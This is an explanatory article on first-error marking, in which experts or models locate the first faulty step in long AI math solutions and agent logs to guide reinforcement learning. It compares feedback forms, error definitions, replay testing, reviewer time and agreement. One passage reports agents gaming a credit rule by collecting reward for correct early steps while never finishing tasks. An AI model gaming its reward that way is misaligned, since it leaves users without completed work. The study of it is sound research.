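# Asking Expert Overseers to Mark the First Error in a Long Trajectory

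## Feedback between a single verdict and a label on every step

First-error marking is a way of reviewing long pieces of work by an AI system. A reviewer called the *locator*, who may be a person or another model, reads the record of an attempt, such as a mathematical proof or the log of an agent's actions, and names the first step that went wrong or states that none did. The method lies between two older ones: passing or failing the whole attempt, which doesn't show where the error is, and judging every step separately, which is precise but slow. Developers want this feedback mainly to train a model to be more likely to repeat its good steps and less likely to repeat its bad ones.

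### Trajectories, policies and reward models

A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task, and it divides into *steps*. The boundaries between steps are a matter of convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study of mathematical reasoning, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to start each step on a new line so that the steps were easy to separate. For an agent, a step is usually an action, such as a web search or a file edit, together with its result. A *prefix* is the part of a trajectory from its start up to a given step.

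Trajectories can be very long. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts trajectories for hard competition mathematics at 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Agent tasks take 10 to 100 turns or more and routinely exceed 100,000 tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model that produces a trajectory is called a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing the next step given the task and the steps so far. In each round of training, the policy produces an attempt, or *rollout*, the attempt receives a score, called the *reward*, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, for example 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not.

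A developer can also train a second model to do the scoring. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to predict whether a trajectory ends in a correct result, and a *process reward model* (PRM) learns to judge each step or prefix. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, built both kinds at DeepMind for grade-school arithmetic. Both models predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step and differed only in their training labels. Each step's label for the ORM was whether the finished solution reached the right answer, which a program can check. For the PRM, the label was whether the steps so far were right, which people had to judge.

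### One solution under four kinds of feedback

Suppose a model has to work out what a theatre has left after a sold-out night. Downstairs there are 17 rows of 24 seats at 15 dollars each, and the balcony has 60 seats at 10 dollars. Wages cost 2,500 dollars and rent 800. The model writes ten steps:

1. Takings are the downstairs tickets plus the balcony tickets.
2. The balcony brings in 60 × 10 = 600.
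3. Downstairs there are 17 × 24 seats.
4. Ten of those rows hold 10 × 24 = 240.
5. The other seven rows hold 7 × 24.
6. 7 × 24 = 158.
7. Downstairs holds 240 + 158 = 398.
8. Costs are 2,500 + 800 = 3,300.
9. Takings are 398 × 15 + 600 = 6,570.
10. The theatre has 6,570 − 3,300 = 3,270 left.

The slip is at step 6, where the product should be 168. The right answer is 3,420.

**A verdict.** The expert writes "fail". A learner can infer that at least one of the ten steps is wrong, and nothing about which.

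How training uses the verdict depends on the algorithm. *ReAPO* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, as the most popular one for tasks with checkable answers. For each problem, the policy produces a group of rollouts, 64 in the original experiments, and each rollout gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's *advantage*, which sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages it. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. If two of eight rollouts solve the theatre problem, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so tokens in the two correct solutions get an advantage of +1.73 and tokens in the six failures get −0.58. Some recent work, such as *Inducing Process Supervision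 from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), skips the division, which would give +0.75 and −0.25.

So the correct balcony calculation at step 2 gets the same downward push as the slip at step 6. The damage is smaller if the correct rollouts also contain that calculation, because they push it back up. If all eight rollouts contain it, the pushes roughly cancel, and the policy learns nothing about a step it ought to keep. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a useless or mistaken step in a successful solution also gets reinforced along with everything else. And if every rollout in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group, a limitation that *VeriGate* (2026) also stresses. On a set of Olympiad-level problems, Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of groups contained no success at the start of training.

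Failed attempts often begin with correct steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), whose method uses a PRM to locate the first error, reports on 3,000 incorrect rollouts in mathematics. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the trajectory on average. Yang and colleagues, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the locator, found that more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step. These figures are approximate because locators make mistakes. Still, if a rollout first goes wrong at step 60, a penalty shared across all its steps also falls on 59 correct ones.

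**A first-error mark.** The expert writes "6". Now a learner can infer that steps 1 to 5 are right and step 6 is wrong, which is six judgements from a single number. The mark cuts the trajectory into a *correct prefix*, steps 1 to 5, and a *faulty suffix*, steps 6 to 10. (Which step deserves the mark depends on what counts as an error, and the definitions compete.)

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. The researchers then labelled every step before the marked one "correct" and the rest "incorrect". After cleaning, this produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

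Marking only the first error leaves the later steps unexamined, and some of them are sound. Step 8, which adds up the costs, is unrelated to the error. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cliff* that little is lost, because everything after the first error builds on a mistake and judging it adds limited information. That is a fair account of steps 7, 9 and 10, but less so of step 8. Agents' logs may well contain many steps like it, because an agent that gets one subtask wrong can still do an unrelated one properly.

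Lightman and colleagues also stopped their supervision at the first incorrect step, and gave labelling effort as one reason. They argue that without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake, so marking that mistake should take an expert about as much effort as giving a verdict. This holds for a reviewer who reads forward until they find an error, but not for one who solves the problem independently, gets 3,420 and rejects the solution without reading step 6. How much time experts save in practice needs to be measured.

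An expert can write a critique, such as "Step 6 is wrong. 7 × 24 is 168, so downstairs holds 408." This marks the error, gives the reason and corrects it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe critiques in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* as more informative than a numerical reward and less work to produce than a full worked solution.

GRPO, however, needs a numerical reward and cannot use a written critique directly. The obvious workaround is to show the policy the critique, let it try again and reward both attempts. Song and colleagues tested this and found that second attempts improved while first attempts barely did, which is a problem when users want a good answer straight away. The policy can also earn this reward without using the critique, and the objective would be just as well defined if the critique were meaningless. Getting a critique's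 content into the first attempt requires additions to the training method.

With **full step labels**, the expert judges all ten steps. Steps 1 to 5 are right, 6 is wrong, and 8 is right. Only this form of feedback is sure to record that step 8 is right. Steps 7, 9 and 10 are hard to label because each follows from the step before but is false about the theatre. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the correctness of such later steps ill-defined, so it labels prefixes instead of single steps.

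Step labels also take a lot of human time. PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues released, has about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 labels per solution. These were school-competition problems with short solutions, but human labels were still too expensive for a controlled comparison of different kinds of supervision, so the researchers used labels from their largest reward model instead. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes human step labels in general as high in fidelity but resource-intensive and limited in scale. Experts who can check a research proof or a week of an agent's engineering work are scarcer than annotators for school mathematics, and the trajectories are longer.

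### How much each form can convey

These forms of feedback can be roughly compared by how many bits they convey. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Feedback that can take N different values conveys at most log₂ N bits. A verdict has two possible values. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) note in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a first-error mark on a trajectory of T steps has T + 1: one for each step that could be the first fault, and one for "no fault". A separate right-or-wrong label on every step has 2^T.

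| Feedback | For the theatre solution | Possible values | Most bits | T = 10 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "fail" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First-error mark | "6" | T + 1 | log₂(T + 1) | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Full step labels | ten labels | 2^T | T | 10 | 50 |
| Critique | a sentence or two | no fixed number | grows with its length | – | – |

When a trajectory grows from 50 steps to 500, the maximum information in a first-error mark rises only from 5.7 bits to about 9, while the maximum for labels on every step rises from 50 bits to 500.

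These are upper limits, and real feedback usually carries less information. If nine attempts in ten fail, a verdict carries only 0.47 bits on average, because failure is the expected result. Full labels can fall much further below their limit. Under the convention that a step counts as correct only if everything up to it is correct, the labels must be a run of "correct" followed by a run of "incorrect", so only T + 1 patterns are possible. An expert who labels 50 steps under that rule conveys no more information than one who writes down only the number of correct steps.

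### Why more bits need not mean better training

Training on verdicts can work in practice, even though they carry so few bits that it might seem close to hopeless. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of low-cost fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a reinforcement learning run that used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the model could learn at most 320,000 bits from the run. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million bits, fewer than the number of parameters in a small add-on to a language model.

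One explanation is that the reward's few bits are all about success at the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, contrasts the reward with ordinary pretraining, where a model learns to predict every next token. Prediction yields vastly more bits, but most of them have little to do with succeeding at a given task. Similarly, in the theatre solution, separate labels on steps 7, 9 and 10 add three bits, but a policy that had learned to multiply 7 by 24 would have gotten all three steps right.

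There is theory on this side too. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the length of the trajectory, provided that the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. In their basic theorem, the error bound grows with length to the power 3/2, so the number of trajectories that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the cube of the length. Theorists consider that mild, but it may not be for someone paying experts to read trajectories of several hundred steps.

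The content of the feedback also affects what the model learns. Uesato and colleagues found that, without reward models, training on final answers and training on worked steps gave nearly the same rate of wrong answers, 23.5% against 22.3%. The reasoning behind correct answers differed far more. With reinforcement learning directly on final answers, at least 12.4% of the correct-answer solutions still contained a wrong step, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. Using an ORM as the source of reward lowered the figure to 5.5%. The ORM learned only from final-answer labels, but its predictions agreed more closely with the step labels than with the final-answer labels, which somewhat surprised the researchers and helps explain the improvement. They warn that this agreement may be specific to their dataset.

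Extra information can even make training worse. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early experiment in which a model located the first wrong turn in each failed agent trajectory, and the training rule gave credit to the turns before it. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent scored 42 points lower than under the same algorithm without that credit, because it earned credit for correct browsing even if it never bought anything. On Search-R1, where an agent searches for information and then answers a question, success fell to zero. The agent earned credit for searching but not for committing to an answer, and 96% of trajectories ended without one. The paper presents these runs as motivation, not as a matched comparison, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight. But the cause is plain enough. The rule that turned marks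 into advantages let agents collect credit for a correct prefix without finishing the task.

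## What counts as the first error

In the theatre solution, step 6 is the first error under every definition in use. The product in that step is wrong, the model never corrects it, and the correct product would have led to the right answer. Agents' logs are less clear-cut, because an agent can make a mistake and recover from it, and the mistake that ruins a run can look reasonable at the time. In these cases, the first error depends on which definition is used, even among definitions that give the same result for an arithmetic error.

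### One log, several possible marks

Suppose an agent has to report a company's total sales for 2025 in euros. Its log has 30 steps, of which five matter here:

- Step 4: the agent opens the 2024 sales file and states that it holds the 2025 figures.
- Step 9: it notices the dates, opens the right file and discards its work so far.
- Step 15: it assumes that every amount is in euros. A currency column shows that some are in dollars, but the agent doesn't look at it.
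- Step 22: it tidies the file and overwrites the only copy with a version that has no currency column.
- Step 30: it submits a total, and an automatic check rejects it.

The annotators who worked with Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a *major mistake* if it contained incorrect information, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. By this definition, the first error in the sales log is step 4, which contains a false statement, even though the agent corrected it five steps later. The second half of the definition covers steps like 22, which states nothing false but makes the right total impossible to reach unless it is undone. The solutions in that study averaged about six steps, so a model had few chances to make a mistake, detect it and start again.

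*The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels prefixes, which gives the same answer. Let the label y(t) be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they don't. A later step can't remove an error from the record, so y(t + 1) ≥ y(t), and the label changes at most once, at the first-error mark. In the sales log, it is 0 up to step 3 and 1 from step 4 onwards. It is still 1 at step 14, even though the agent has the right file open by then and is no longer working with anything wrong. This can't happen in the paper's main analysis, which assumes reasoning without self-correction.

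One could instead label each prefix by whether the agent's current work is sound. The labels would be 0 up to step 3, 1 from step 4 to step 8, 0 from step 9 to step 14, and 1 from step 15. This describes the run better, but the label changes three times, and a binary search for the error relies on it changing only once.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by command-line coding agents. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. If experts marked the first mistake in every run, counting even those the agent later repaired, they would mark most of the successful runs.

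For failed agent runs, researchers mostly look for the *decisive error* instead. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the idea precise in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. In these systems, several models with different roles take turns to act. Let τ be the trajectory, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t, and replace that action with a correct one. Everything before step t stays as it was, and the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Call the new trajectory τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if the change turns failure into success:

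Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0.

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one gets the mark:

t* = the smallest t for which Δ(i,t) = 1.

In the sales log, the result depends on what "adjusted" means. If the agent opens the right file at step 4 but otherwise carries on as before, it still assumes at step 15 that everything is in euros and still fails, so the decisive error is step 15. But if the adjustment makes all the later actions correct, it also removes the assumption at step 15. Step 4 then passes the test and is marked because it comes earlier. On that reading, almost any early mistake is decisive, however well the agent recovered from it. The formula allows this reading, though the researchers probably didn't intend it, since they note that not every mistake in a trajectory leads to failure.

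Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in *LongRCA Bench*, a collection of 1,140 failed agent runs with human labels. They look for the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that is relevant to the failure and still unrepaired when the run ends. Steps that only carry out, pass on or expose an earlier error don't count. This definition rules out steps 4 and 30 and leaves step 15.

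The same split occurs in real logs. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Who&When run in which a web-browsing agent couldn't get some documents. The Who&When annotators marked this failure, at step 3. But the agent in charge switched to a file-handling agent, and the work continued until step 33, when that agent tried to read a file at a path that didn't exist. Barke and colleagues mark step 33 because they look along the causal chain for the earliest failure from which the system doesn't recover.

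They also call their target the first *unrecoverable* failure, which is slightly different. A log shows whether an agent recovered, but deciding whether it could have recovered means considering other ways the run might have gone. The sales agent could have looked at the currency column at any point from step 16 to step 21, and only step 22 made failure certain. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the action that takes the system into a state from which failure inevitably follows. Taken literally, that is step 22. It is easy to confuse this with the step where the failure originates, which here would be step 15. The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) marked the originating step, yet Zhang, Feng and colleagues list that benchmark's target as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable.

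Zhao and colleagues avoid the confusion by marking three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the *lock-in* after which they observed no recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. In one of their examples, an agent's command to enter a code repository fails silently at step 2. By step 6 the agent is committed to building a website in the wrong directory, but no error message appears until step 23. Across 1,184 failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median first sign at about step 16, so a reviewer who marks the first visible failure will often be many steps late. Lock-in usually came much sooner than the first visible sign. It fell on the same step as the decisive error in 39% of runs, but in 44% the agent had three or more steps to recover.

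| Rule | Source | Mark in the sales log |
|---|---|---|
| First major mistake | Uesato and colleagues | 4 |
| First prefix that contains an error | *The Weakest Link Tells It All* | 4 |
| Earliest decisive error, if all later actions become correct | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 4 |
| Earliest decisive error, if the agent otherwise carries on as before | Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 15 |
| Earliest decisive error left unrepaired | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 15 |
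| Action that makes failure inevitable | *Who is Introducing the Failure?* | 22 |
| First visible sign | Zhao and colleagues | 30 |

### Where the deviation began

The problem may have started even before step 15. Suppose the agent had already written in its plan at step 2 that the company records all its sales in euros. At step 15, it would then only be acting on that assumption.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure from its decisive step. It borrows terms from the engineering of dependable computers, where a *fault* is a candidate cause, an *error* is a deviation in the system's state, and a *failure* is a violation of what the task required. The *origin* is the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. The *decisive step* is the step whose correction would have avoided the failure.

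The researchers had Claude, an AI model, locate the origins in 88 Who&When runs, then compared them with the human labels for the decisive step. The two matched in 40 runs. In 37 the origin was earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. In the other 11 the origin was later, and most of those human labels marked a real error that the agents later repaired, as in the run that Barke and colleagues describe. The researchers checked these 11 cases by hand, but they have no figures on how far human annotators would agree with Claude on the rest.

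The 37 earlier origins are harder to interpret. If correcting the plan would have saved the run, the Who&When rule of marking the earliest decisive error should also have put the mark on the plan. The human annotators may have applied the rule loosely, or may not have regarded a doubtful assumption as a mistake until an agent acted on it. The choice affects training because a mark at step 15 leaves step 2 in the correct prefix, so a learner would treat writing an unchecked assumption into a plan as good work.

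### Testing a mark by replay

Someone who calls an error decisive is making a claim about what would have happened after a different step. A log only records what happened after the step that was taken, so the direct way to test the claim is to run the trajectory again from that point with a different step.

Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) did so in *TrajAudit*, a study of agents that fix bugs and add features in whole software repositories. Their benchmark, RootSE, consists of 102 failed runs in which human annotators marked the earliest decisive error. For a random sample of 30, the annotators wrote a corrected version of the marked step, such as a sound diagnosis in place of a flawed one, without consulting the reference solution. They left everything before that step unchanged and let the agent continue under its original settings, and all 30 runs succeeded.

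This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered. Thirty successes in 30 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere above about 90%. But as the researchers point out, the result doesn't prove that the marked step was the only cause of failure. It also doesn't show whether the step was the earliest decisive one. To check that, they would have to correct earlier suspect steps and see whether the agent still failed.

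An agent can also behave differently each time it runs, so some of the 30 might have succeeded on a second attempt with no correction. To measure a correction's effect, one could resume from the same prefix many times with it and many times without it. If the sales agent succeeded in 18 of 20 replays after a correction at step 15, and in 6 of 20 when it had to rewrite that step itself, the correction would have added 60 percentage points to its success rate. Replays cost money, nearly a dollar per run by the estimate that Wang, Xie and Huo cite for coding tasks. They also require an environment that can be reset, which is easy with a code repository but not when the agent has emailed a customer.

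Changing a step can also save a run when the step had nothing wrong with it. Wang, Xie and Huo formally define a step as decisive if some replacement for it, with all earlier steps unchanged, leads to success. At step 1 of the sales log, the agent could have written itself a note to check every date and currency. That would probably have saved the run, which makes step 1 decisive and the earliest possible choice, although it wasn't an error. In practice annotators avoid this result by first judging whether a step is an error at all. They can't get that judgment from replays, which can only show which errors mattered.

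### Harmless errors, omissions and poor choices

Suppose the sales agent writes the wrong date in a note that it never uses again. Under the instructions that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators, the date is incorrect information and should be marked, even though the term "major mistake" suggests otherwise. Someone looking for the decisive error would skip it, because correcting the date wouldn't change the result.

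For the same reason, a run that succeeded can't contain a decisive error, since the formula requires Z(τ) = 1. This requirement suits a developer debugging failures, but not someone checking proofs, who wants to catch an invalid step even when the conclusion is true.

An omission has no step of its own in the log, so the natural solution is to mark the step where the missing item was due. If the theatre solution had left out the rent, the overseer would mark the line that gives the total costs as 2,500 dollars. Barke and colleagues count skipped steps and omitted information as failures. Their checklist includes steps where the rules or the plan required one action and the agent did something else. In a 162-step software repair from *LongRCA Bench*, the marked error is an instruction at step 27 to write new code that reads a program's output. The instruction leaves out the need to connect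 that code to the function that uses it.

Overlooking an existing error is a different kind of omission. Under the rules of Zhang, Feng and colleagues, the mark stays on the step that introduced the error, even if a checker later misses it.

Some steps are poor choices without being wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps for the same failure. The paper argues that both marks can be valid, and its expert annotators took different views in up to about 60% of cases. Its benchmark therefore keeps every annotator's marks, along with the reason for each and the action the agent should have taken, and ranks steps by the share of annotators who marked them.

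Other definitions leave less room for such disputes. Under the rule that Uesato and colleagues used, a roundabout method is not a mistake if it can still lead to the right solution. Under the *TrajAudit* guideline, an agent may explore wrong hypotheses, and an error begins only when the agent settles on a flawed direction. A purely counterfactual test would be stricter. If an agent ran out of time, the test could count a slow but valid method at step 3 as the error, because a quicker one might have led to success.

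### Several errors, or somebody else's

Long runs often go wrong more than once. Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second, causally independent fault that also contributed to the final failure in 26 of 95 runs, not counting crashes of the software around the agents.

Suppose the sales agent also counts one region twice at step 20. If the rest of the run stays the same, correcting only step 15 or only step 20 leaves the total wrong, so neither error is decisive. The Who&When formula can still pick step 15, because it lets later actions change to ensure correctness. The rule in *DCFA* (2026) for this situation is to mark the step whose correction reduces the failure most. That requires a measure of partial failure, such as the distance between the reported total and the true one.

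Wang, Xie and Huo avoided the problem by keeping only runs with exactly one failing test, which cut their candidates from 364 to 102. Their 30 successful replays therefore come from runs where a single correction was most likely to work. The success rate could be much lower in runs with several failing tests.

Sometimes there may be no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *diffuse causation*, where harm emerges from the interaction of many actions that are each reasonable, and is attributable only to the participating agents together. A reviewer who must enter either a step number or "no error" can't record such a run properly. Barke and colleagues let their AI judge answer "inconclusive", and a form for human experts could offer the same option.

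An instruction can also contain the first error. Suppose a manager agent writes "add up the euro amounts in this file", and a second agent does exactly that. Zhang, Feng and colleagues mark the instruction if it already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out without repairing it. They mark the recipient's step only if the recipient departs from the instruction or adds a decisive error of its own. They can mark the original task only if it explicitly contradicts the official test. They record the responsible agent separately, and it need not be the agent that produced the marked step.

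In 10 of the 59 runs by automatically assembled teams that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. Marking the team's final answer as the first error in such a run would penalise agents for correctly answering the question their manager asked.

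## Expert time and agreement when reviewers read forward

The simplest way to mark the first error is to read the trajectory from the beginning, judge each step and stop at the first wrong one. A reviewer who reaches the end without finding an error records "no error". On the theatre solution, the expert reads six steps, writes "6" and moves on. Skipping steps 7 to 10 saves time and avoids the awkward task of labelling steps that build on the wrong product.

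Lightman and colleagues adopted this rule after trying a slower method. In the first phase of building PRM800K, labelers judged several alternative next steps at each point, and could write their own if all the alternatives were bad. The solution then continued from a good step. Many solutions grew long with reasonable steps that made little progress, and labelers spent a lot of time on these uninteresting attempts. In the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, the model wrote each full solution in advance, and the task ended as soon as the labeler rejected a step.

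*Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a guide to a feature of the annotation tool Potato, describes a default mode in which the reviewer clicks on the first incorrect step and the software labels all the other steps by the same rule that Uesato and colleagues used. The guide recommends this mode for fast labelling when one can assume that errors are unrecoverable. Reviewers who want to judge each step separately can switch to another mode, which also lets them mark a step as neutral, for example when an agent rereads a file unnecessarily.

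### What the location costs on top of a verdict

Lightman and colleagues argue that, without an answer key, marking the first error takes an expert about as much work as judging whether the solution is correct. That is true of an expert who reads the steps in order, but marking can take more work for one who jumps around. Someone who notices that the takings at step 9 look too low can fail the theatre solution at once, but has to go back through the earlier steps to find the slip in the multiplication.

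When an answer key or an automatic test can show whether a trajectory failed, experts spend almost all their time locating the error. The PRM800K labelers had no reference solutions, but they did have the correct final answers, so they could have given most verdicts by comparing two numbers. Nearly all their reading went into locating errors. Every log in Who&When came from a run that had already failed, so the experts spent all their hours finding and explaining the error.

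An answer key also becomes a worse guide to the reasoning as problems get harder. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which experts marked the first error. Among solutions that reached the right answer, the share with at least one faulty step was 3.5% on grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% on school-competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% on two Olympiad-level sets (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The solutions came from open-weight models of 2024 and earlier, and current models may well do better. But on problems that are hard for the model, an overseer who cares about the reasoning has to read it even when the answer is right, and then the argument of Lightman and colleagues applies again.

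### How much reading the rule saves

Compared with labelling every step, the saving is easy to work out. Suppose that each trajectory has T steps and that a share q of them contain an error. In the faulty ones, let r be the average position of the first error as a fraction of the length. A reviewer reads all T steps of a correct trajectory and rT steps of a faulty one, so the average share read is

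(1 − q) + qr,

and the share saved is q(1 − r).

If each trajectory has 50 steps, 60% of the trajectories contain an error, and the first error is at step 18 on average, then q = 0.6 and r = 0.36. The share read is 0.4 + 0.216 = 0.616, so reviewers read an average of 30.8 steps per trajectory instead of 50. This value of r is realistic for mathematics. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the correct opening made up 34% of a failed attempt on average, and the faulty step itself adds 2% in a 50-step trajectory.

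The saving shrinks when most trajectories are correct, because the reviewer has to read those to the end. If 10% are faulty, reviewers read an average of 46.8 of the 50 steps. The share of correct trajectories under review tends to rise as a model improves at a given set of tasks, unless the team chooses to review mostly suspect ones, as Lightman and colleagues did. In their second phase, only 13.2% of the solutions were correct.

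Late errors also reduce the saving. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces *TrajErrBench*, a benchmark of failed agent runs for testing error-finding systems. The decisive errors in these runs often come in the middle or towards the end. The agents first question a customer or explore a code repository, and only then make the decisions that can ruin the run. If the first error falls 80% of the way through instead of 36%, the saving in the example drops from 38% to 12%.

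Steps are also an imperfect measure of time. An expert has to understand the task before judging any of the work. If that takes as long as reading 20 steps, the comparison is between 70 and 50.8 units of effort, and the saving falls from 38% to 27%. The steps that a first-error reviewer skips may also be quicker to judge. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled every step of 200 solutions to recent Olympiad problems, under the rule that any step based on an earlier mistake is itself incorrect. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect. Since a solution can have only one first error, at least 580 of those steps came after one, so stopping at the first error would have spared the experts at least 31% of the steps. It would probably have saved a smaller share of their time, because an expert who has found a false lemma can reject the steps that use it with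 little thought.

#### When the reviewer has to read on

The formula assumes that the reviewer can stop at the first mistake, but they can't if the definition excludes repaired errors. In the sales log, a reviewer looking for the earliest unrepaired error finds the wrong file at step 4 and has to read on to step 9 to learn that the agent corrected it. They then reach the currency assumption at step 15 and have to read to the end of the log, at step 30, to make sure that the agent never corrected it.

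Agents often recover from their mistakes, even in runs that fail. In a sample of 50 failed runs, annotators working with Qi and colleagues found 381 local errors, or 7.6 per run. Fifty of these errors were decisive, and the agents later repaired 62% of the rest. A reviewer who stopped at the first mistake in these runs would often have marked one that did no harm.

The added reading depends on how far the reviewer looks ahead. If they read 15 steps past the error in each faulty trajectory of the 50-step example, the average number of steps read rises from 30.8 to 39.8. If they read every faulty trajectory to the end, the saving disappears, although they still record only one step in each.

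Reviewers can also work backwards. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and key presses. Their annotators first confirmed the final failure, then traced it back to the earliest step that introduced a new causal error, excluding steps that only inherited an earlier one. In the sales log, a reviewer using this method would go from the rejected total to the mixed currencies and then to step 15, and might never need to look at step 4.

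Working backwards can take more reading than working forward. If the error is at step 18 of 50, a reviewer who reads every step from the end reads 33 steps to reach it, while one who reads forward and stops there reads 18. The backward reader must also check earlier steps to make sure none of them caused the problem. Working backwards saves time when the error is late, or when the reviewer can trace the causes of the failure and skip the steps in between. It also requires a known failure to start from, so it can't be used to decide whether a proof is correct.

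### Measured hours

Who&When gives the clearest figures for the time experts take to locate a single error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues report that its three annotators, all experts in AI agents, spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the 184 logs, or about 27 minutes of expert time per log. The 126 logs from automatically assembled teams average about 9 steps, and the other 58 average about 52. Across all the logs, the average is 22 steps, so the experts spent a little over a minute per step.

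Much of this effort went into checking facts outside the log. If an agent had searched the web without finding an answer, the annotator had to visit the same websites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Annotators also had to compare several mistakes by different agents and decide which one had led to the failure.

Full step labels on Olympiad mathematics took much longer. In *Hard2Verify*, grading one solution took an average of 90 minutes and reviewing the grades took another 63. The longest solution took up to four hours. The total was over 500 hours for 200 solutions, or about 16 minutes per step. Pandit and colleagues used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

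The gap between one minute and 16 minutes does not show how much time full labels add. A step in an Olympiad proof can be a dense paragraph that invokes several theorems, and the annotators had to check that each theorem's conditions held. Each solution also went through three rounds of review. Marking only the first error in the same proofs might have taken nearly as long, since most of the time could go to reading up to that error.

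Settling this would take a timed experiment in which experts mark only the first error in some trajectories, chosen at random, and label every step in the rest. No published study seems to have done this. Potato's guide describes its first-error mode as fast but gives no timings. The public PRM800K records include the time spent on each solution, but labelers in the second phase always stopped at the first error, so those records contain no fully labelled group for comparison. For now, the formula predicts how much less people would read, but the saving in minutes is unknown.

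### How often experts choose the same step

A mark is only useful for training if another competent reviewer would have put it in about the same place. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance. If they agree on a share p of the items, and would agree on a share c by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. *Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more raters.

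When raters pick one step out of many, chance agreement is low and kappa stays close to the raw percentage agreement. Kappa can be much lower than that percentage when most answers to a yes-or-no question are the same. Uesato and colleagues had two raters check arithmetic solutions that all reached the right answer. The raters agreed in 87% of cases on whether the reasoning was fully correct, but kappa was only 0.34. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, because both raters passed most of the solutions.

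The table collects the published figures for agreement on the location of the error. It includes *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which extended first-error marking to science and logic problems. The last column matters as much as the third, because almost every team filtered its raters or its trajectories.

| Source | Material | Agreement on the step | Conditions behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
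| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school arithmetic | 92%, κ = 0.915 | 21 of 91 candidates admitted, 4 later removed |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mathematics, four levels | First three experts agree on 48–67% of faulty solutions | About 30% of solutions discarded |
| Sun and colleagues | Science and logic | All three agree on 72–92%, depending on the subject | Measured after raters had exchanged reasons; about 15% discarded |
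| Wang, Xie and Huo | Coding agents | κ = 0.78 | 102 runs kept from 500 candidates |
| Qi and colleagues | Customer-service agents | κ = 0.91 | Raters saw suggestions from three models |
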